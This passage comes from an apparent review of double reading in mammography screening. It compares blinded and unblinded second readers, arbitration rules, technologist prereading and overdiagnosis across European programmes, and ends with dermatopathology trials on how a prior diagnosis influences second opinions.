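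The panel disagreed about how much this gain matters. Ten members voted to call the benefits "small", nine voted for "moderate" and one abstained. The panel noted that double reading helped more when the readers were less experienced, and that it increased recalls and false alarms when both readers read at least 5,000 mammograms a year. The English readers all had to meet that threshold, yet their programme found more cancers with fewer recalls. A second reader can therefore still be useful when both readers are experienced, at least where an arbiter settles disagreements.

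### Which women benefit

If the second reader's extra cancers came mostly from one group of women, a programme could save money by reading everyone else's mammograms only once. Breast density is an obvious way to choose that group, because dense glandular tissue can hide a tumour, while fatty tissue is nearly transparent on a mammogram. Von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues therefore divided the Danish women into four density groups.

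| Breast tissue | Women | Sensitivity, first reader | Sensitivity, two readers | Net extra cancers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost entirely fat | 15,587 | 72.6% | 77.9% | 6 |
| Some dense tissue | 21,673 | 68.2% | 75.1% | 17 |
| Mostly dense | 14,787 | 62.0% | 69.0% | 13 |
| Very dense | 2,761 | 44.4% | 47.2% | 1 |

Double reading raised sensitivity in every breast-density group, and the researchers concluded that single reading would harm women whatever their density. The evidence for this is weaker for women with fatty breasts. The difference in sensitivity for them was not statistically significant (p = 0.07), and the programme had to screen about 2,600 of them to find each extra cancer, roughly twice as many as in the two middle groups.

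But the comparison depends on which reader the programme keeps. If it had kept only the second reader, it would have found 17 fewer cancers in the fatty group instead of 6. The radiologists also disagreed about who belonged in that group. Each put about 35% of the women there, but they agreed on only 28%. Until software can measure density reliably, a programme would need a second radiologist to help decide which women need only one reader.

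The Barcelona data count against another option, reserving double reading for women attending for the first time, who have no earlier mammograms for comparison. Only 1 of the 11 extra cancers was in a woman at her first screen, although these women made up a fifth of the total. Similarly, in an older film study in the panel's review, double reading found 32% more small invasive cancers at first screens and 73% more at later ones.

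More recent evidence suggests that a second reader helps about equally at first and later screens. Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues (2026), in *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, analysed 401,682 women from the English trial. The second reader alone flagged 9.8% of the cancers that either reader flagged at first screens, and 10.9% at later screens. These figures include cancers diagnosed after the screen, up to and including the next screen.

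### Two studies that found no significant gain

Posso and colleagues reported that double and single reading in Barcelona had similar detection rates, at 5.17 and 4.78 per 1,000 (p = 0.768). A standard test gives that p-value if it treats the two strategies as separate groups of women. But the study compared both strategies on the same women, so chance differences between groups cannot explain the 11 extra cancers. It is uncertain how far the result applies elsewhere, because with so few extra cancers, the underlying gain could easily be half or nearly twice as large.

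Their cost calculation doesn't depend on that test. Double reading cost €183,523 more than single reading, or about €6.40 per woman. Each extra cancer therefore cost €16,684, about twice the average for a cancer found by single reading (€8,287), and they concluded that double reading did not appear to be cost-effective. They also calculated the cost of double reading only at first screens, which was €53,312 for the one extra cancer found.

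The extra cancers predictably cost more than the average one, since the first reader has already found the easier cases. Whether €16,684 is too much depends on what the earlier diagnosis is worth to the woman, which the study did not measure. Posso and colleagues called for studies of long-term outcomes. The potential savings from dropping the second reader also vary by country. Coolen and colleagues pointed out that the Dutch programme spent €66 per examination in 2014 and that less than 10% of this went on radiologists, so it would save little.

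An Iranian study can serve as a warning about small samples. In *Performance of Double Reading Mammography in an Iranian Population*, Moradi, Ganji and colleagues (2013) had two blinded radiologists read the mammograms of 339 women. The radiologists disagreed about whether to recall in 132 cases, only one of which turned out to be cancer. Moradi and colleagues concluded that double reading brought no significant improvement.

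Yet one extra cancer among 339 women is about 3 per 1,000, nearly four times the English gain, and a single case is compatible with a wide range of true rates. The women also differed greatly from a screening population. Some had come for diagnosis rather than screening, and the two radiologists flagged 36% and 44% of the breasts they examined.

### Would a lone reader read the same way?

Coolen and colleagues cautioned that their first readers had a second reader to catch what they missed, and this caution applies to all these comparisons. Yee reports in *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?* that English first readers knew they were reading first, and Taylor-Phillips and colleagues gave a similar warning.

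This could bias the results in either direction. A first reader who counts on a colleague to catch mistakes may search less carefully. A lone reader would then find more cancers than the records suggest, so the records would overstate the number that a second reader adds. But a first reader who knows that an arbiter will reject false alarms may recall women more freely. A lone reader would then be more cautious and might miss some cancers that first readers now catch, so the records would understate the number that a second reader adds. They would also overstate the number of recalls that arbitration prevents.

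The objection would remove the gain altogether only if English readers found nearly 10% more cancers when working alone than they do as first readers. Screening records cannot rule this out, because every reader in them had a partner. In Denmark, radiologists who had worked as both first and second reader read 69% of the mammograms, but they too always had a colleague reading the same images.

Many second readers could also see the first reader's verdict, because only 12 of the 33 English centres blinded them. If some copied "normal" verdicts, the figure of 627 underestimates what blinded second readers could add.

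Quinn and colleagues avoided most of this problem by including only blinded readings. At least one reader flagged 3,931 of the women who had cancer or received a diagnosis by the next screen:

- both readers flagged 3,251
- only the first reader flagged 262
- only the second reader flagged 418

The second reader alone therefore supplied 10.6% of these cancers. The difference from 8.89% cannot be attributed to blinding, because Quinn and colleagues also counted cancers diagnosed after the screen. At least 392 of the 3,931 women were not diagnosed at the screen where a reader flagged them. Some must have developed a new tumour later, but in others the arbiter or the clinic probably dismissed a real one.

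The second readers flagged more of the cancers than the first readers while recalling fewer women (19,033 compared with 20,563). They may have been more experienced. Some may also have looked up the first reader's verdict and let it guide them, which Quinn and colleagues acknowledge was possible despite the blinding. The Dutch count, an increase of 13.3%, is still the cleanest for blinded reading, though Dutch readers also differ from English ones in how readily they recall women.

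### Are the extra cancers worth finding?

The most serious objection is that a second reader tends to find cancers that look less dangerous than those the first reader finds. More of them are ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), in which the abnormal cells have not spread beyond the milk ducts. The invasive ones are smaller and more often grade 1, the grade that usually grows most slowly.

| Characteristic | England, first reader | England, second reader only | Netherlands, first reader | Netherlands, second reader only |
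|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCIS, share of all cancers | 22.0% | 30.5% | 17.5% | 25.6% |
| Low grade, share of DCIS | 8.9% | 17.0% | 15.7% | 23.8% |
| Grade 1, share of invasive cancers | 24.7% | 32.3% | 39.8% | 59.0% |
| Grade 3, share of invasive cancers | 20.9% | 14.9% | 12.4% | 14.8% |

In England, the extra invasive cancers averaged 14.2 mm, compared with 16.7 mm for the others, and fewer had spread to the lymph nodes. The Dutch series had only 82 extra cancers, and the only statistically significant difference in the table was in the grade of invasive tumours.

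Some of the extra cancers are probably overdiagnosed, and the harm to those women can be considerable. Of the 82 Dutch women whose cancer only the second reader flagged, all but one had surgery, and 20 had a mastectomy.

One reply is that screening is meant to find small, early tumours, and that most of the extra cancers were not of the mildest kind. In England about two thirds of the extra invasive cancers were grade 2 or 3. These made up roughly 280 of the 600 extra cancers whose type was known. More than half of the extra DCIS was high grade. Posso and colleagues also cite evidence that finding DCIS reduces the number of interval cancers, which could not happen if all DCIS were harmless.

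The overall rate of overdiagnosis also matters. Queen Mary University of London's *Benefits of NHS breast screening programme outweigh the small risk of overdiagnosis* estimates that 3.7% of screen-detected cancers in the English programme are overdiagnosed, after adjusting for differences between women who attend screening and women who don't. The unadjusted estimate was 9.5%, according to *Breast cancer overdiagnosis rates are low in mammography screening*. An earlier British review led by Michael Marmot put the figure at 19% of the cancers diagnosed in women invited for screening, as *U.K. panel seeks to end confusion on breast screening* reports.

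None of these estimates is specific to the second reader's cancers, which are presumably overdiagnosed more often than average. A rough estimate can assume that the risk of overdiagnosis rises in proportion to the share of DCIS, which was 1.4 times as high among the extra cancers in England. Between 5% and 26% of the extra cancers would then be overdiagnosed, and at least 460 of the 627 would be worth finding. But the risk may not follow this proportion. If 19% of all 7,055 cancers were overdiagnosed, that would be about 1,340 cases, which could in principle include all 627.

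Interval cancers would be a better test. The European Commission's panel pooled three studies and found 22% fewer interval cancers with double reading, or 172 per 100,000 mammograms instead of 220. Such a result can be circular, however. In Barcelona, 16 interval cancers occurred after double reading. Posso and colleagues gave the figure for single reading as 27, which is those 16 plus the 11 extra cancers found by double reading. That assumes all 11 would have caused symptoms within two years, which is the point in dispute. Von Euler-Chelpin and colleagues made the same assumption, and the pooled figure is open to the same doubt to the extent that its studies did too.

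In the Dutch study, the second reader raised sensitivity by between 2 and almost 10 percentage points, depending on how many of the 82 extra cancers would otherwise have become interval cancers. Two readers found 698 cancers, and 162 interval cancers followed, a sensitivity of 81.2%. The first reader's sensitivity alone would have been 71.6% if all 82 had become interval cancers and 79.2% if none had. Coolen and colleagues could not narrow this range because every woman in their study had two readings.

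## Screening programmes compared: second readers who see the first verdict and those who do not

Coolen and colleagues had no comparison group of women, but an earlier study in the same part of the Netherlands did. In that study, second readers were blinded to the first verdict in some months and unblinded in others. A much larger English study compared centres that had already chosen either blinded or unblinded second reading. Blinding was associated with more recalls in the Dutch study and fewer in the English one.

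### Alternate months in the southern Netherlands

*Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) reports the Dutch study, which covered 87,487 digital mammograms from July 2009 to July 2011, with two years of follow-up. The second reader saw the first reader's decision only in alternate months. The programme recalled every woman whose readers disagreed.

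| | Blinded months | Unblinded months | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 44,491 | 42,996 | |
| Recall rate | 3.3% | 2.8% | <0.001 |
| False alarms, share of women screened | 2.6% | 2.2% | 0.002 |
| Cancer detection rate (per 1,000) | 7.4 | 6.5 | 0.14 |
| PPV | 22% | 23% | 0.51 |
| Sensitivity | 83% | 76% | 0.01 |

Klompenhouwer and colleagues estimated that blinding produced a net increase of 0.9 cancers detected and 4.4 recalls per 1,000 women. About one in five of the extra recalls therefore led to a cancer diagnosis, which is close to the rate for the programme's recalls overall.

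The difference in detection could easily be due to chance. The evidence on sensitivity is firmer because sensitivity also depends on interval cancers, which fell from 2.1 to 1.5 per 1,000 with blinding. But the whole study had only about 160 interval cancers, and a rough 95% confidence interval for the gain in sensitivity runs from 2 to 13 percentage points.

Interval cancers also help in assessing overdiagnosis. Screen-detected and interval cancers together totalled 8.9 per 1,000 women in the blinded months and 8.6 in the unblinded months, so the two groups probably had similar amounts of cancer to find. With blinding, screening detected 0.9 more cancers per 1,000 women, and there were 0.6 fewer interval cancers. This suggests that two thirds of the additional cancers would have caused symptoms within two years, but both differences are so uncertain that the fraction is only a guess.

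The study also gives a first estimate for the copying model, in which a second reader repeats some share of the first reader's "normal" verdicts. Coolen and colleagues found that blinded second readers in this region detected about 0.8 additional cancers per 1,000 women. If seeing the first verdict reduces detection by 0.9 cancers per 1,000, unblinded second readers were adding nothing. That is hard to believe, and the data don't establish it, since the true loss could be anywhere between zero and about 2 per 1,000.

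The additional recalls led to more biopsies among women without cancer. Weber, Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015), in *Comparison of the diagnostic workup of women referred at non-blinded or blinded double reading*, counted the biopsies in the same two groups. Among women whose tests found no cancer, doctors did 2.6 ultrasound-guided needle biopsies per 1,000 screens after blinded reading and 1.4 after unblinded reading. The rates for X-ray-guided biopsies were 5.9 and 4.7. Together, that is roughly 2.4 more biopsies per 1,000 screens after blinded reading. The share of biopsies that found cancer did not differ significantly between the groups.

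Monthly alternation is a good design, though not quite a randomised one. Both groups came from the same programme, and women did not choose their month according to how radiologists would read the images. But the radiologists knew which arrangement was in force, so first readers may have recalled more women in months when the second reader could not see their verdict. In that case, some of the increase did not come from the second reader.

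### Adding an arbiter to the Dutch data

The Dutch researchers then examined how arbitration would have changed these results. A third radiologist went back to the discordant cases among 84,927 of the screens and decided whether to recall each woman. In *Arbitration of discrepant BI-RADS 0 recalls by a third reader*, Klompenhouwer, Weber and colleagues also tested a narrower rule, under which the third radiologist decided only the discordant cases in BI-RADS category 0 and the programme still recalled the other discordant cases automatically. BI-RADS is a standard scale for grading mammograms, and Dutch readers use category 0 for findings that need more images but are not very suspicious.

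| What happens to discordant cases | Second reader | Recall rate | Cancers found per 1,000 | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall them all | Blinded | 3.4% | 7.5 | 83.2% |
| Recall them all | Unblinded | 2.8% | 6.6 | 76.0% |
| Arbitrate low-suspicion cases only | Blinded | 2.8% | 7.3 | 81.2% |
| Arbitrate low-suspicion cases only | Unblinded | 2.5% | 6.5 | 74.6% |
| Arbitrate them all | Blinded | 2.2% | 6.8 | 76.0% |
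| Arbitrate them all | Unblinded | 2.3% | 6.3 | 72.7% |

Blinded reading with full arbitration has the same sensitivity as unblinded reading without arbitration, but recalls about a fifth fewer women. The narrower rule, which sends only low-suspicion recalls to arbitration, looks better still. With blinding, it recalls as many women as the old unblinded arrangement and finds 81.2% of cancers instead of 76.0%. It works because only about 7% of low-suspicion recalls turned out to be cancer, so an arbiter can dismiss many of them at little risk.

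These figures are projections. The third radiologist was judging old cases, and no woman's care depended on the answer, so an arbiter in a working programme might be more cautious.

In the same cases, the readers agreed more often when the second could see the first verdict. Per 1,000 women screened, they disagreed about 19.2 in the blinded months and 8.3 in the unblinded months, and agreed to recall 14.4 and 20.2 respectively. The difference was clearest for low-suspicion findings. By the rates in the narrower study, both readers flagged about one in six of these when blinded and just over half when unblinded. This fits the suspicion that second readers copy the first verdict most when the image is unclear.

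The region later adopted both changes. *Trends in the pre-operative diagnosis and surgical management of axillary lymph node metastases* gives 2015 as the year of the switch to blinded reading, although Coolen and colleagues describe blinded reading there from July 2013. According to Geertse's doctoral thesis on the Dutch programme, *From training to audit* (2026), the region's readers worked blinded by 2017, and a third radiologist decided the cases on which they disagreed.

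### English centres with and without blinding

Cooper and colleagues had far more data, from 1,119,191 women who attended 43 English centres, but less control over it because each centre had already chosen its own practice. All the centres sent discordant cases to arbitration. Outcomes were similar whether or not second readers saw the first verdict.

| | Second reader blinded | Second reader unblinded |
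|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 382,490 | 736,701 |
| First reader wanted to recall | 5.09% | 5.35% |
| Second reader wanted to recall | 4.73% | 5.18% |
| Recalled after arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| PPV | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Sensitivity, three years' follow-up | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Specificity | 96.9% | 96.7% |

The differences in recall rate, PPV and specificity were statistically significant, but those in detection and sensitivity were not. The study is large enough to make a gain in sensitivity from blinding of more than about 1.3 percentage points unlikely, unless differences between the centres concealed it.

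Second readers disagreed with 38.6% of first readers' recalls when blinded and 33.0% when unblinded, which is the clearest sign of copying. Cooper and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for the woman's age and screening history and for differences among centres and second readers. For women at their first screen, the estimated chance that the second reader would back a recall was 69.8% when blinded and 74.7% when unblinded.

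When the first reader's verdict was "normal", blinding the second reader to it made no difference to the recall rate. The model's estimates for first screens were 2.33% recalled with blinding and 2.32% without. In the raw counts for all women whom the first reader had passed, second readers recalled about 1.7% with or without blinding.

Cooper and colleagues reported the effect of blinding on final recalls as odds ratios, where a ratio below 1 means fewer recalls with blinding. Each ratio applies to a particular group, because the size of the effect depended on the woman's age and whether she had been screened before.

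| Women | Odds ratio | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 60, at their first screen | 0.923 | 0.864 to 0.986 |
| Aged 60, at a later screen | 0.871 | 0.829 to 0.915 |
| Of average age (59), at a later screen | 0.869 | 0.826 to 0.913 |
| At the six centres that used both arrangements | 0.883 | 0.834 to 0.933 |

The paper's abstract gives an overall result of 0.923, but the estimated effect was larger for women who had attended before, who made up nearly four in five of the total. For cancer detection, the odds ratio for all women was 1.029 (0.970 to 1.089), so the data are compatible with a small gain or none.

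### How much of the English difference is due to blinding?

First readers, who had no earlier verdict to copy, also recalled fewer women at times and places where the second reader was blinded. Before adjustment, their odds of recalling a woman were about 5% lower in the blinded group, and the odds of a final recall were lower by about the same amount. The whole unadjusted difference in final recalls could therefore arise because centres that blind their second readers tend to recall fewer women anyway.

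Cooper and colleagues also suggest that a first reader may behave differently when a colleague will see the decision, or may become better at reading through practice at judging independently. If so, blinding would partly explain the first readers' lower recall rate too. Their data cannot separate these possibilities from differences in staff or in the women screened.

The comparison is fairer in the six centres that used both arrangements, because differences between centres matter less there, and the odds ratio was still 0.883. But in England the first reader chooses whether the second reader sees the first verdict. If first readers who preferred to blind their colleagues also recalled fewer women, the same result would appear even if second readers never copied the first verdict. The model adjusted for the habits of second readers but not of first readers.

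The rates of disagreement are harder to attribute to differences in reading habits. First readers in the unblinded group recalled women more freely, so their recalls presumably included more doubtful cases. The second readers should therefore have rejected more of them, yet they rejected fewer. Nor did they recall more of the women whom the first reader had passed, as they should have if they too recalled freely by habit. Some mixture of habits could produce this pattern, but a simpler explanation is that second readers copied the first readers' recalls.

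The size of the effect is plausible too. If unblinded second readers had rejected 38.6% of first-reader recalls instead of 33.0%, about 2,200 more women in that group would have gone to arbitration. Assuming that agreed recalls always stood, English arbiters dismissed roughly three quarters of discordant cases in the blinded group. At that rate, copying would account for about 2.3 needless recalls per 1,000 women, close to the actual difference in final recalls of 2.0 per 1,000. The match is partly luck, because a recall that a colleague was willing to copy is probably more convincing than the average discordant one, and first readers' habits also differed.

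### Why the two countries' results point in opposite directions

The two programmes combined their readers' verdicts differently. Under the Dutch "either" rule, one reader's recall was enough, so blinding the second reader could change the outcome only for women the first reader had passed. If unblinded second readers sometimes decided against a recall because the first reader's verdict was "normal", blinding them would produce more recalls, more cancers found and more false alarms, as it did.

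In England, when the second reader copies the first reader's decision to recall, the case usually skips arbitration, and most of the recalls added this way are false alarms. Blinding the second reader to the first verdict removes these extra recalls, which raises the positive predictive value (PPV) and leaves sensitivity roughly unchanged.

The Dutch projections support this account because they apply both rules to the same women. When the programme recalled all discordant cases, blinding raised the recall rate from 2.8% to 3.4%. When an arbiter reviewed all of them, blinding lowered the rate from 2.3% to 2.2% and raised PPV from 27.5% to 31.2%. Cooper and colleagues observed the same two changes in working English centres.

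### Do unblinded readers hold back their own recalls?

The combination rule does not fully explain the difference between the Dutch and English results. Blinding raised recalls in the Dutch programme, so unless the first readers changed their behaviour, unblinded second readers there must have held back recalls they would otherwise have made. The English second readers showed no detectable sign of doing this. Both groups read the same kind of image with the same kind of information about a colleague's opinion, so one would expect them to react similarly.

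A rough calculation shows how much the reactions differed. It assumes that Dutch first readers recalled the same share of women in both kinds of month, and that blinded readers disagreed equally often in each direction.

| | Netherlands, blinded | Netherlands, unblinded | England, blinded | England, unblinded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of first-reader recalls the second reader rejected | 40% | 16% | 38.6% | 33.0% |
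| Recalls by the second reader alone, per 1,000 women | 9.6 | 4.5 | 16.1 | 16.0 |

The Dutch figures depend on those two assumptions, but the loss of about 5 second-reader recalls per 1,000 women depends only on the first. By this estimate, seeing the first verdict affected Dutch readers far more than English ones, in both directions.

One possible reason is that the second reader's vote had different consequences in the two countries. A Dutch reader who saw "recall" knew that the woman would go to hospital whatever they wrote, so there was little point in objecting. If they saw "normal" and disagreed, their vote alone would send her there. In England, disagreeing with a colleague was easier because it only meant asking for a third opinion. This would explain both rows of the table, but no study has tested it by changing the rule for the same readers.

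Differences between English centres might also be masking some restraint among second readers who saw the first verdict. Readers in the unblinded group seem to have recalled women more readily in general. If this was as true of second readers as of first readers, the second readers would have recalled roughly 17 women per 1,000 on their own without any copying, instead of the 16 they did recall. Seeing the first verdict may therefore have reduced their recalls by about 1 per 1,000, well below the Dutch reduction of 5.

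The English labels are also imprecise. A second reader whose software displayed the first opinion may not have looked at it before deciding, which would make copying of either kind look rarer than it is among readers who do look. Copying of recalls was still detectable despite this imprecision.

Finally, second readers in England may have been less likely to abandon a recall because the first reader disagreed. Cooper and colleagues found that second readers performed better than first readers, whether or not they were blinded to the first verdict, and suspected that senior staff more often read second.

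### Deferring to a more experienced colleague

Results from Scotland make that last explanation more plausible. de Vries and colleagues analysed 83,265 examinations, each judged by two of 11 readers. The readers formed 81 pairings, counting the same two people in reverse order as a separate pairing. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

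Kappa averaged 0.58 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.96. Agreement was higher when the first reader had more years of experience (correlation 0.33) and lower when the second reader did (−0.24). The strongest predictor was the difference in experience between the two readers (−0.40), and second readers agreed most with colleagues who had much more experience than they did.

In Scotland, de Vries and colleagues compared each reader's agreement with the same partners when reading first and when reading second. Agreement differed significantly between the two orders for 4 of the 10 readers with enough data. The order would not have mattered if colleagues agreed with experienced readers simply because they were more often right. The researchers took the difference as a sign that second readers were not forming fully independent opinions, although the records did not show who had looked up the first verdict.

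The difference in experience accounts for only about 16% of the variation in agreement among the pairings. The p-values are probably too low, because the same 11 people appear repeatedly in the 81 pairings.

De Vries and colleagues found no link between agreement and the recall rate or the cancer detection rate, and concluded that they had observed no harm to the service. This is weak reassurance, because the detection rates were too noisy to reveal a moderate loss of cancers. They ranged from 0 to 31.1 per 1,000 across pairings, and the smallest pairing had read 118 examinations, in which only one cancer would be expected. The study also left out interval cancers.

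They suggest that newly qualified readers could start as unblinded second readers to learn from the first opinion. Their own results are a reason for caution, because new readers are the most likely to defer and deferring does the most damage in that role. New readers could learn just as much by seeing their colleague's opinion after recording their own.

Deference does save work. A pair with a kappa of 0.8 sent 36 fewer cases per 1,000 to the arbiter than a pair with a kappa of 0.4. But when the arbitration list is short, a manager cannot tell from its length whether both readers are good or one is following the other.

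### Showing radiologists the technologist's opinion

Since 2003, technologists who take screening mammograms in the Netherlands have also checked them for signs of cancer, although they are not official readers. When a radiologist opened an examination that had worried the technologist, the computer gave a visible and audible warning. Both radiologists could receive this warning, so even blinded readers were not wholly independent of each other.

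*Added Value of Prereading Screening Mammograms for Breast Cancer by Radiologic Technologists*, by Geertse, Setz-Pels and colleagues, reports a test of the warnings. From September 2017 to May 2019, the programme displayed them only in alternate months. The study covered 109,596 women, 41 technologists and 14 radiologists. Two radiologists read every examination without seeing each other's verdicts, and a third settled disagreements. Every six weeks, a supervising radiologist reviewed the cases in which a technologist had raised a concern but the radiologists had not recalled the woman.

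| | Warnings hidden | Warnings shown |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,291 | 56,305 |
| Recalled by the radiologists | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Cancers found by the radiologists, per 1,000 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| Added by the later review | 51 recalls, 19 cancers | 2 recalls, 1 cancer |
| Total recall rate | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| Total cancers found, per 1,000 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| PPV of all recalls | 30.6% | 26.2% |

Technologists raised a concern about 2.5% of examinations in both groups. Calculated from the counts in Geertse's thesis, the recall rate for these women was 33% when radiologists could not see the warning and 45% when they could. Among women without a warning, the rate was 1.25% when warnings were hidden and 1.35% when they were shown. Seeing no warning therefore did not make radiologists noticeably less willing to recall a woman. This resembles the English pattern, in which second readers were swayed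 by a colleague's alarm but not by a verdict of "normal".

The technologists caught some cancers that the radiologists had missed. In the months when their warnings were hidden from the radiologists, the supervisor recalled 51 women because of those warnings, and 19 had cancer. Eleven of those cancers appeared as suspicious calcium deposits, which the technologists seemed to be especially good at spotting. Nine of the 19 were DCIS, so some may have been overdiagnosed. The programme found at least as many cancers with fewer recalls by using the technologists' opinions after the radiologists had recorded their own.

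The study has two limitations. Only two supervisors handled the later reviews, and they may have had better judgement than the average radiologist who saw a warning during ordinary reading. The study also had no data on interval cancers, so it cannot show whether hiding the warnings led the programme to miss cancers.

The Dutch programme has since changed the order. In Lorenz (2021), *Prereading of Screening Mammograms by Technologists May Not Improve Interpretation*, Geertse explains that radiologists now read the images first, see any warning immediately afterwards, and may then change their decision. She added that research was still needed to show whether this works better. The radiologist who has just passed the case as normal now weighs the warning, which a supervisor did in the trial.

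## Controlled experiments on showing a checker the first verdict

English second readers backed more recalls when they could see the first verdict. They may have been copying it, or the centres that showed it may have had different habits. Experimenters can separate these explanations by randomly choosing which cases come with a first verdict, as researchers in the United States did with skin biopsies.

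### The same slides, with and without a colleague's diagnosis

In *Effect of Prior Diagnoses on Dermatopathologists' Interpretations of Melanocytic Lesions*, Elmore, Eguchi and colleagues (2022) tested 149 dermatopathologists (pathologists who specialise in skin) on slides of pigment-cell growths, which range from harmless moles to melanoma. The participants' diagnoses fell into five classes of severity, from benign growths (class I) to the more advanced invasive melanomas (class V).

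In the first phase, each participant diagnosed one of five sets of 18 biopsies without seeing anyone else's opinion. At least a year later, they received the same set again, though according to UCLA Health's *Want a second opinion?* they were not told it was the same. This time, a random subset of the cases came with a real diagnosis from another dermatopathologist. It was always more severe or milder than the participant's own first-phase diagnosis, with the direction chosen at random. For the remaining cases, the researchers said no earlier diagnosis was available.

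Those remaining cases are essential because pathologists who look at a slide twice often change their diagnosis without any prompting. The trial therefore compared how often participants changed their diagnosis in a given direction with and without a colleague's diagnosis pointing that way.

The participants gave 5,322 diagnoses over the two phases. They were 1.52 times as likely to move to a more severe class when they saw a colleague's more severe diagnosis as when they saw none, and 1.38 times as likely to move to a milder class when they saw a milder one. These ratios imply that the colleague's diagnosis caused about a third of the upward changes (0.52 ÷ 1.52) and just over a quarter of the downward ones, and that the rest were ordinary inconsistency.

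The Hospitalist (2022) gives separate ratios for participants whose first-phase diagnosis was correct and those whose diagnosis was incorrect. A diagnosis counted as correct if it matched the consensus of three expert pathologists.

| Participant's first-phase diagnosis | Chance of a more severe reading after seeing a more severe diagnosis, relative to seeing none (95% CI) | Chance of a milder reading after seeing a milder diagnosis, relative to seeing none (95% CI) |
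|---|---|---|
| All | 1.52 (1.34–1.73) | 1.38 (1.19–1.59) |
| Correct | 1.96 (1.31–2.93) | 1.37 (1.14–1.64) |
| Incorrect | 1.46 (1.27–1.68) | 1.32 (1.07–1.64) |

The "correct" row measures harm directly, because the colleague's diagnosis always differed from the participant's own and so was wrong whenever the participant had been right. Participants who had been right were still almost twice as likely to move to a more severe diagnosis, which in practice could lead to needless treatment. A move to a milder one could leave a melanoma undertreated.

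The ratio of 1.96 for correct diagnoses has a wide confidence interval that overlaps the one for incorrect diagnoses, so it does not show that people who are right are easier to sway. Participants who were right may also have changed their minds less often on their own, in which case the same number of persuaded people would produce a larger ratio. The table also gives no evidence that they were harder to sway.

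The size of the effect probably depends on how hard the cases are to diagnose. Kathleen Kerr, the trial's senior author, suggests in the University of Washington's *Pathologists giving second opinions are influenced by knowledge of first diagnosis* that the effect was large because these biopsies are so difficult. She adds that second opinions also matter most for hard cases. The same reasoning applies to mammograms, where it was on low-suspicion findings that unblinded Dutch readers agreed much more often than blinded ones.

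Other features of the trial may have made the effect look smaller than it is in practice. AJMC's *Second Opinions Likely Influenced by Initial Dermatopathology Diagnosis* (2022) reports that some participants may have kept notes from the first phase, which could have led them to ignore the colleague's diagnosis in the second phase. People may also resist influence better in a test than in routine work.

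### What the participants thought about their own judgement

Before the trial, the researchers asked participants how an earlier diagnosis affected their second opinions. About 69% said it influenced them somewhat, 31% said it did not influence them at all, and none said it influenced them greatly, according to Healio's *Second opinions often influenced by first diagnosis* (2022). The article also reports that 85% preferred to see the earlier diagnosis before giving a second opinion.

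Participants who said they were not influenced were influenced too. Their chance of moving to a milder diagnosis rose about as much as everyone else's. Their chance of moving to a more severe one rose by a factor of 1.29, compared with 1.64 among those who admitted some influence. This difference was not statistically significant, so the trial does not show whether they were somewhat less suggestible than their colleagues.

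A pathologist would find this hard to discover from experience, because one who reads the first report and then agrees with it never finds out what they would have concluded without it. Agreement feels like confirmation of the diagnosis, and it probably is most of the time.

Some deference is more deliberate. Elmore said in The Medical Republic's *Should doctors be blinded to first opinions?* that clinicians who know a colleague's diagnosis say they want to support the colleague and avoid upsetting them. This probably explains little of the trial's result, since the participants were judging test slides and had no colleague to upset. In a hospital department, tact would presumably add to whatever influence the trial measured.

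### From influence to accuracy

The trial's main limitation is that participants saw only diagnoses that differed from their own earlier ones. In practice, the second pathologist would often have given the same diagnosis as the first, and when the two differ, the first is sometimes right. The trial measured how strongly a conflicting diagnosis influences a second pathologist, but not whether second opinions in ordinary practice would be more accurate if pathologists gave them without seeing the first diagnosis.

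An invented example shows how strong influence can leave accuracy unchanged. Suppose two pathologists each diagnose 60 of 100 cases correctly, and their errors are independent. When the second sees a conflicting diagnosis, they adopt it a quarter of the time, whether or not it is right. (The example ignores the cases in which both are wrong in different ways.)

| | Second pathologist blinded | Second pathologist sees the first diagnosis |
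|---|---|---|
| Both right | 36 | 42 |
| Only the first right | 24 | 18 |
| Only the second right | 24 | 18 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 22 |

The second pathologist loses 6 correct diagnoses and gains 6, so is still right in 60 cases. But at least one of the two is now right in only 78 cases, down from 84. In the 6 lost cases, both now give the same wrong answer, so nobody has a reason to ask for a third opinion.

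If the first pathologist were the better of the two, seeing their diagnosis would make the second more accurate. When a local pathologist refers a slide to a specialist, the more expert person reads second, so copying the first diagnosis would do more harm than good. Second pathologists might also find correct diagnoses more persuasive than wrong ones, which would favour showing them the first diagnosis.

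Members of the same research group studied the net effect with a different set of readings. In *Histopathological diagnosis of cutaneous melanocytic lesions*, Kerr, Longton and colleagues (2022) compared three ways of diagnosing 100 biopsies, 20 from each class of severity. The first used a single pathologist. The second combined the diagnoses of three pathologists who worked blinded. In the third, each pathologist saw the earlier pathologists' diagnoses. The result for a group of three was the class that at least two members chose, or the middle class if all three differed.

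| | Single pathologist | Three, blinded | Three, unblinded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses | 65.3% | 69.2% | 69.9% |
| All three chose the same class | | 49.9% | 59.8% |
| All three chose different classes | | 9.4% | 4.6% |
| All three agreed, among groups whose result was wrong | | 19.0% | 29.9% |

Blinded and unblinded groups were about equally accurate, and both did modestly better than a single pathologist. This is similar to the invented example, where seeing the first diagnosis changed how often the pathologists agreed but not how often the second was right. From these figures, about 6% of all blinded groups and 9% of all unblinded groups were unanimous and wrong. Unanimous groups were therefore wrong about 12% of the time if blinded and 15% if unblinded.

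Doctors treat agreement as a sign that a diagnosis is safe. In the unblinded groups, the third pathologist was 0.56 points more confident on a six-point scale after agreeing with both predecessors. Participants mostly used only the top three points of that scale. Easy cases would account for some of this link, since people agree on them and feel sure of them. But Kerr and colleagues found that the extra confidence also accompanied wrong diagnoses. For one invasive melanoma in the most severe class, 7 of 16 unblinded groups chose a class at least two levels too low, and 2 of those 7 were unanimous.

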